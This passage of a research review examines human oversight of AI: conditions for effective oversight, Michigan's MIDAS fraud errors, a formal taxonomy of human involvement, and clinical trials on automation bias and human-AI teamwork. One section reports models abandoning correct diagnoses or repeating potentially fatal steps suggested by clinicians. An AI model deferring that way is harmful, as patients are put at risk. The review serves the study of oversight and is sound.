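Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person needs if the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. Their four conditions are:

- *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
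- *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which a person may lose through exhaustion or boredom;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

In one hypothetical case, a hospital uses software to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor may overrule the score but cannot see the test results and vital signs behind it. The doctor has causal power if overruling the score changes the treatment. If staff still followed the score, overruling it would be what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". In this example, the doctor is also alert and wants to do the job well.

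The doctor in this arrangement still lacks epistemic access. Suppose a laboratory error gives the software another patient's blood result, and the software produces a low score. The doctor may notice that something is wrong when examining the patient, but if the only warning sign is in the patient's real blood result, the doctor has no reason to question the score. Overruling scores on instinct would not solve this, because the doctor would overrule correct scores too.

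Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, so the same doctor might know enough to judge software that diagnoses a visible rash. They also point out that Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act mentions understanding a system's output but never its input. A provider could therefore argue that it had complied even if the sepsis doctor could not check the data.

The definition is deliberately vague because different uses of AI call for different amounts of knowledge and power. This vagueness makes it more useful for diagnosing why a reviewer is failing than for predicting how many errors a reviewer will catch. The paper is also conceptual and does not test the conditions in an experiment.

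An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that the conditions affect one another. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is about how participants saw their own role, so it does not show that a meaningful choice would have helped them prevent crashes.

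Good intentions are the hardest condition to write into a rule. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions or conflicting interests, but argues that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

### When roles conflict

If a hospital asks one physician to sign off 300 AI results in an afternoon, it is clear who is accountable for each result, but the physician has no time to correct errors. Accountability can also discourage correction. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output stand if they fear they cannot justify the override.

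Using a human as friction, to slow a process down, conflicts with ordinary management. Suppose a law requires a pharmacist to approve automated refills so that they go out more slowly. If the pharmacy judges its staff by refills per hour, a pharmacist who does what the law intended will look like a poor employee.

One person may also be given two aims that can conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring by an AI system and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot do both. An insurer's physician would face a similar conflict if the company wanted both fair decisions and lower spending.

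People can also use one role to hide another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can say they are needed to catch errors, and they may be right. But Crootof and colleagues point out that if lawmakers accept this argument without question, they may overlook other remedies, such as requiring the software to perform better. They suggest requiring the system's designers to state the person's role if lawmakers won't.

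### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MIDAS, used fixed rules called logic trees, not modern AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, MIDAS sent claimants a questionnaire when an employer's wage records did not match their claim. If a claimant did not reply within 10 or 14 days, MIDAS recorded intentional fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant denied any intent to mislead.

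The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she never saw her questionnaire, was charged $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

Crootof and colleagues use MIDAS to show the danger of leaving people out. They report that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those with a human reviewer, but these figures come from different stages of the state's review. Michigan Public reported the 93% figure in *State review* (2016), when the state had rechecked only some of the cases. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of 40,195 automated findings and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, so the 44%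 should be compared with 85%.

Even at the lower rate, about 9,900 fraud findings were wrong after an investigator had received the case, so human involvement clearly did not make the system safe. The comparison cannot show how much it helped, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The agency said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, so they may have differed in other ways from those the software decided alone.

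The figures also omit any accusation that an investigator dropped, because the agency rechecked only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty. The published rates are therefore consistent with investigators catching most of the false accusations or none of them. Suppose investigators received 100 accusations, of which 85 were false, as in the automated group. If they upheld all 15 true accusations, and 44% of everything they upheld was false, they upheld about 12 false accusations and caught the other 73, or 86% of the errors. But if only 44% of the accusations they received were false, they could have upheld every one and caught no errors.

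A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said most of the people concerned had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

Partway through rechecking the cases with staff involvement, the agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72% of reversals arose because it had averaged wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $400 in each of 13 weeks, and so to have hidden wages while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. All other reasons accounted for reversals in about 13% of the cases rechecked by then. Most of the errors found in these cases therefore came from a rule the agency had adopted, and a more attentive investigator who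 followed the rule would have made them too.

The investigators also had poor information. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, reported that some records were lost or corrupted when the agency moved to MIDAS, and that MIDAS could not read faxed documents. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a consulting firm advising the agency proposed that examiners review the system's recommendations but get a manager's approval if they disagreed. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

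Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. Such a ban ensures that a person takes part, but it helps claimants only if that person can depart from the logic tree.

### A formal account of human involvement

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use mathematics to distinguish real involvement from the appearance of it. They start with the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of what computers can and cannot calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the person is the oracle. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs, and stopping the program does not count as an output. This gives three types of arrangement:

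- In *trivial monitoring*, the program makes no real queries, so the person can only let it finish or stop it. A doctor who can block an AI-written discharge letter but cannot change it is in this position.
- In *endpoint action*, the program makes exactly one real query, and the person's answer becomes the output. A judge who reads a risk score and then sets bail is an example.
- In *involved interaction*, the program makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. A lawyer and a chatbot might draft a contract this way, each responding to the other's changes.

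Trivial monitoring corresponds to a total function, which gives an output for every input without help from the oracle, here the human. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns the whole problem into a single question for the oracle. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which can consult the oracle repeatedly and use each answer to choose the next question. With the same oracle, Turing reductions can solve more problems than many-one reductions can. Chiodo and colleagues therefore argue that involved interaction has the most potential to use a person's knowledge and values.

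A fixed list of questions does not count as involved interaction, because the program could combine them into one question. Twenty yes-or-no questions are equivalent to a single question with 2^20 (about a million) possible answers. A person could answer the twenty questions but could not search a million options, so mathematically equivalent arrangements can differ greatly in practice.

The doctor with the discharge letter is a human in the loop under Crootof and colleagues' definition, even though the doctor has no influence on what the letter says. Even when software does query a person, the answer may add nothing if the software could have produced it itself. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of asking a person "What is 1+1?", and MIDAS staff who applied the same logic tree as the software were in a similar position. Chiodo and colleagues also class the lender's part in the SCHUFA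 case as trivial monitoring, because the lender relied so heavily on the score.

The type of arrangement does not determine whether it works, so Chiodo and colleagues add a list of ways in which it can fail.

| Where the failure lies | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| AI components | Unexpected inputs or outputs; harmful changes as the AI adapts; other unexpected behaviour |
| Process and workflow | Too little power, independence, reaction time or support for the person; unrealistic expectations; late notification |
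| Human-machine interface | Incomprehensible or incomplete outputs; a poor user interface; too little training; other gaps in knowledge |
| The person | Cognitive bias, including automation bias; fatigue; unsuitable intentions; stress or overload; lack of courage |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or social expectations; other external pressures |

They illustrate the list with the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where the alarm system did not use AI but relied on a person to act. The alarm sent a message to an employee on his third day in the job, but the message did not give the fire's exact location. He had to phone a guard, who was supposed to make the six-minute climb to the attic to check but went to the attic of the building next door. The employee called his manager instead of the fire brigade and could not reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm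 and the call to the brigade. The message was incomplete, the training inadequate and the procedure slow, so "human error" would be a poor summary. French practice also kept alarms from alerting the brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts.

Chiodo and colleagues expect each arrangement to fail in its own way. Trivial monitoring leaves people passive, so they may get tired, trust the machine too much or lack the confidence to stop it. Endpoint action depends heavily on how clearly the system presents its output, because the person has only one chance to respond. In involved interaction, frequent exchanges can hide how little effect the person has on the result.

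They want the law to require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction, where the stakes are high. Their case for involved interaction is theoretical, and they accept that it will not suit every context. They also argue that errors unavoidably become harder to attribute as a person and an AI system influence each other more. If a lawyer and a chatbot produce a brief over fifty exchanges, a misreading of a precedent may have begun with the lawyer's question, the chatbot's answer or a later edit. A complete log would make the error easier to trace, but it could not show what the lawyer would have written if the chatbot had answered differently.

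## How often do clinicians catch an AI's mistakes?

Researchers measure how often clinicians catch an AI system's errors by testing them on cases with known answers. They plant errors in the advice, or use a real system's own mistakes, and count how often clinicians follow the wrong advice. Clinicians have done so between about one time in six and four times in five, depending on the experiment and the form of the advice. Some of them would have made the same mistake without any AI, and in several of the experiments researchers cannot distinguish those mistakes from ones the advice caused.

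### Early experiments with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard scale based partly on how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

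When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. But Diagnostic Imaging noted that the study did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard.

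Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included a baseline in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians had to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

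Jabbour and colleagues found that ordinary AI predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm. The explanations showed which parts of an image had influenced the model, but clinicians apparently could not tell from this that the model was biased.

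### Newer trials

Chatbots give advice in fluent prose, and doctors can choose when to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors who knew about chatbots' weaknesses would still follow bad advice. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

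Physicians given only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the first on its three sound cases, it must have chosen the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the flawed ones. Consulting the recommendations was voluntary, so that 62% may include correct diagnoses by physicians who never looked at the flawed advice, as well as by those who caught the error.

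AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same ones with Lunit, a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. Lunit's errors were real, not simulated, but the researchers chose the cases to include many of them. On the 14 cases where Lunit had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

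Lunit's false alarms did not make readers less accurate, as its missed cancers did. On 14 healthy mammograms that Lunit had wrongly marked, readers gave the all-clear 21% of the time without AI and 39% with it. Low scores on Lunit's marks may have reassured them. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of ten readers marked a suspicious area on a healthy mammogram when working alone, but only two did so after Lunit marked three areas with scores of 35% or less. When Lunit missed a cancer, readers had no score to question. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the fall in cancers found, so the AI probably mainly affected how readers judged what they saw.

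Clinicians and software can also make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all with hard-to-diagnose conditions. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only 140, chosen at random.

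When the assistant was wrong and the doctors could see its suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the suggestion was hidden, their diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Most of the agreement might therefore have occurred anyway, so the first figure doesn't measure how often doctors deferred to the assistant. The difference between the two rates was 17 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

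### Adoption and resistance in the CORA study

Two rates measure how well people rely on AI. The adoption rate is how often a person who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. The resistance rate is how often a person who was right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. A doctor who accepted every AI answer would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and a doctor who ignored the AI would have the reverse.

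*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with CORA, an AI assistant for dermatology. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then answers a question and cites the passages it used. It can run on several models, but the researchers used Llama-4 Scout for this experiment because a clinic could run it on its own computers.

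Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer, and kept or changed their original choice. The invitations did not disclose that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

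Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The adoption rate was 64.3% and the resistance rate 64.6%, so the physicians neither obeyed CORA blindly nor ignored it. The counts in the paper make it possible to work out what happened to all 736 decisions:

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Ended right | Ended wrong |
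|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA both right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Physician and CORA both wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | 736 | 608 | 128 |

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physician ended with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. The resistance rate is almost twice as high because it leaves out the 44 decisions in which the physician had also been wrong, none of which were corrected. A hospital that wants to know what share of its software's errors physicians will correct needs the lower figure.

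The same counts show what review was worth. Let A be the share of decisions in which the physician was wrong and the AI right, here 171 of 736 or 23.2%. Let B be the share in which the physician was right and the AI wrong, here 48 of 736 or 6.5%. Then:

- Gain over the physician alone = A × adoption rate − B × (1 − resistance rate)
- Gain over the AI alone = B × resistance rate − A × (1 − adoption rate)

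This calculation uses the paper's counts, but Chanda and colleagues do not report the result. In the first line, 110 corrections minus 17 harmful reversals gives a net gain of 93 correct decisions, or 12.6 percentage points. The measured gain was 11.8 points. The formula gives a higher figure because it omits six more reversals, in which CORA agreed with a physician's correct answer but the physician changed it anyway.

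In the second line, the physicians avoided 31 of CORA's errors but rejected 61 of its correct answers, a net loss of 30 decisions, or 4.1 percentage points. The six further reversals bring the loss to 4.9 points. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher on these questions by accepting all its answers.

Better resistance alone would not have closed the gap. Even if the physicians had kept all 48 of their correct answers when CORA was wrong, they would have needed an adoption rate above 72% to beat it. Reviewers have less room to add accuracy as models improve. Suppose a newer model left A at 23% but cut B to 1%. A perfectly resistant reviewer could then add at most one point to the model's accuracy, and would lose that point by rejecting one in 23 of the model's correct answers on cases the reviewer had initially got wrong. However,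 the formula counts all errors equally, and a clinic might accept several unnecessary biopsies to avoid one missed melanoma.

### When a citation supports the wrong answer

CORA's citations were meant to help physicians decide when to trust it, and they partly did. When a physician and CORA disagreed in a way that could change the result, CORA was right 84% of the time if the physician thought at least one cited passage supported its answer, and 67% of the time if not. It was therefore reasonable for physicians to give more weight to answers that seemed supported.

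| Physician's view of the citations | Adoption rate when CORA was right | Resistance rate when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Once a citation seemed to support an answer, though, the physicians were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. A physician who sees a relevant passage may feel they have finished checking.

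The study does not prove that citations caused the physicians to give in. The researchers didn't vary the quality of the citations, and physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing might have been more likely to see support for it in the text. The low resistance rate is also based on only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

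The study also cannot separate CORA's help from the benefit of thinking about a question twice, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. Physicians were instructed not to consult books or colleagues. In a clinic, a doctor with doubts could look up the full guideline or examine the patient's skin again.

### Do experience, training or explanations help?

In most of these experiments, experienced clinicians are better at resisting wrong advice, but the size of their advantage varies greatly. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Among trainees in their first three years, the share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% with a sound estimate to 45.3% with a misleading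 one. Among those in their fourth or fifth year, it fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

That result was far better than the 45.5% that very experienced radiologists managed in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but the errors were easier to spot. The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. The trainees also read written descriptions of the scans, so someone with textbook knowledge would notice a low risk estimate beside a description of an obviously malignant lump.

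Senior radiologists also followed subtler AI errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before giving their own, they followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases. The least experienced did so in 41.7% and the most experienced in 30.0%, though each group had only two members. Forming an opinion first made little difference, as radiologists who had already given a rating changed it to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

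It is less clear whether training in AI helps. Everyone in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but not whether untrained ones would have done worse. In a follow-up trial with 72 trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

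Studies conflict on whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who saw a wrong AI rating first followed it 36.1% of the time, but only 17.8% of the time when the AI also displayed a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Jabbour and colleagues had found no such protection from image-based explanations. One possible reason is that breast radiologists can compare a heatmap with a lesion on the same image, while hospital doctors with less training in reading images are less able to do so. Practice may also explain the difference, since Pesapane's radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms.

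Written explanations can help or harm, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the share of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses that radiologists adopted. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

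| Form of the advice | GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, out of 20 | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 7 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to an improved ability to judge the advice. That is a plausible explanation for why they did better than radiologists who saw the list, but those who saw a single diagnosis had almost nothing to evaluate and went along with its errors about as rarely. The comparison also rests on four to seven wrong diagnoses for each form of advice, and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong answer alone.

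The list may have caused most of the harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of others. Doctors use such lists in their own reasoning to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early, but the format may not protect them from errors in someone else's reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people defer more to an output when it is harder to check independently. This suggests that an explanation is useful if it makes checking easier, but most of these experiments measured whether people had an explanation, not how quickly they could check it.

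### Do the tests resemble practice?

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Researchers need many errors because they cannot learn much from 40 readers who each see only one error. The shares below come from the studies' own counts.

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% in the group with flawed advice | Planted |
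| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About 50% | Planted |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | The software's own, in selected cases |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 38% | The assistant's own, in hard cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% after the first ten mammograms | Planted |
| Pesapane's experiment | At least 30% | Planted |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 20–35% | The chatbot's own |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | The assistant's own |

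A dermatologist checking the lesions that DERM clears would encounter a missed cancer in about one of every 500, whereas a reader in the eye-tracking study encountered one in almost a quarter of cases.

Frequent errors in a study could make reviewers look better than they would be in practice, because noticing several mistakes in an hour gives a reviewer reason to become suspicious. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which presents a safety test for medical AI, makes the related point that high accuracy can increase the risk of an error passing undetected. Bainbridge's operators had the same problem because very little happened on the displays they watched.

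Other features of the tests could make reviewers look worse. No patient suffers if a participant is careless, and most participants could not order another test or ask a colleague. Researchers may also plant errors in cases that clinicians would have got right alone, while a real system may fail mostly on cases that are hard for everyone. The Milan researchers accordingly say their results show the direction of the bias and that it can change, but not how often it occurs in real screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed several of these experiments and similarly concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

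In one real screening programme, radiologists seemed more likely to doubt the AI than defer to it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study of 54,991 women, in which radiologists discussed whether to recall a woman for more tests whenever a radiologist or the AI flagged her mammogram. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag alone.

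The radiologists may therefore have dismissed correct warnings, a low adoption rate in the CORA study's terms. Or they may have picked out the few AI flags that deserved attention, which would by itself produce a high share of cancers among the women they recalled. Only follow-up of the women they did not recall can distinguish these explanations, and the investigators planned to look for cancers that appeared later in that group.

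## Do clinicians and AI together do better than either alone?

The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology assistant, were more accurate with it than alone, but less accurate than CORA would have been by itself. The first comparison matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy AI for its doctors, and the second to one deciding whether a doctor must check every AI diagnosis. Neither comparison shows whether more patients recover. That takes a trial that follows patients, and such trials are rare. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task.

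### Better than the clinician, worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compares results across different tests using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone.

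The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but scored 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. One research team found this pattern with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

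In later work, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) also found a similar pattern for generative AI, using AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on much less evidence because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. A meta-analysis of 52 studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that in healthcare, teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

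*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known medical example, a trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit to physicians ran from −4 to 8 points, which, as Sánchez notes, excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

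It is unclear why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, since GPT-4's score when working alone came from a prompt the researchers had refined. But the trial did not test this explanation.

GPT-4 was more helpful for deciding what to do next for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a later trial led by Goh with 92 physicians and five cases, it raised their scores by 6.5 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that physicians who used it also took about two minutes longer per case. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Consilium* that adding a physician did not automatically improve on GPT-4 alone.

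### Who should go first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more structured way for physicians and AI to collaborate. They reused Goh's cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a physician. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 entered their own answers first.

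| Study | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (CORA) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Both groups in Everett's trial clearly beat physicians who used only conventional references. They scored slightly below the AI alone, but that difference could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the improvement on Goh's result, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. But their participants were more used to chatbots than Goh's were. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI second, so that group's gain may partly reflect the chance to reconsider.

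Whether physicians saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers made no significant difference to the overall score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Among those who answered first, consulting the AI raised the score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

One possible reason is that the physician's answers influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. This happened even though they had told the AI to disregard the physician's answers while forming its own.

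Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect in simulations based on 61 published cases. They gave each case to 21 configurations of eight AI models, first alone and then with a clinician's proposed diagnoses and next steps. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, though some of that gain probably came from copying. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for the most resistant configuration, which used Gemini 3 Pro, did not fall.

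The misleading lists also included harmful next steps, and the models sometimes repeated these as their own recommendations. Expert raters thought some of these steps could lead to a patient's death. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of those potentially fatal steps at least once, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%.

A model that rarely accepts a clinician's wrong suggestions may also reject correct ones. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, while GPT-5's reasoning versions did so about 6% of the time. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis, GPT-5 switched in only about 27% of cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

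This matters for review because a doctor may take the AI's agreement as independent confirmation. If the doctor types "probably pneumonia" and the AI then diagnoses pneumonia, it may only be repeating the suggestion. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before telling it the doctor's opinion, at least with models that are easily swayed. The doctor could still write down an opinion first without showing it to the AI, but in the Milan experiment, forming an opinion first did little to protect radiologists from wrong AI ratings.

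### AI Consult in Kenya

In the largest tests with real patients, the AI reviews the clinician's work instead of the other way around. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records system. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. As an officer fills in the record, GPT-4o checks it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to read a red alert before continuing, but can then reject the advice.

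*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinicians who did or did not have the tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

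In 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

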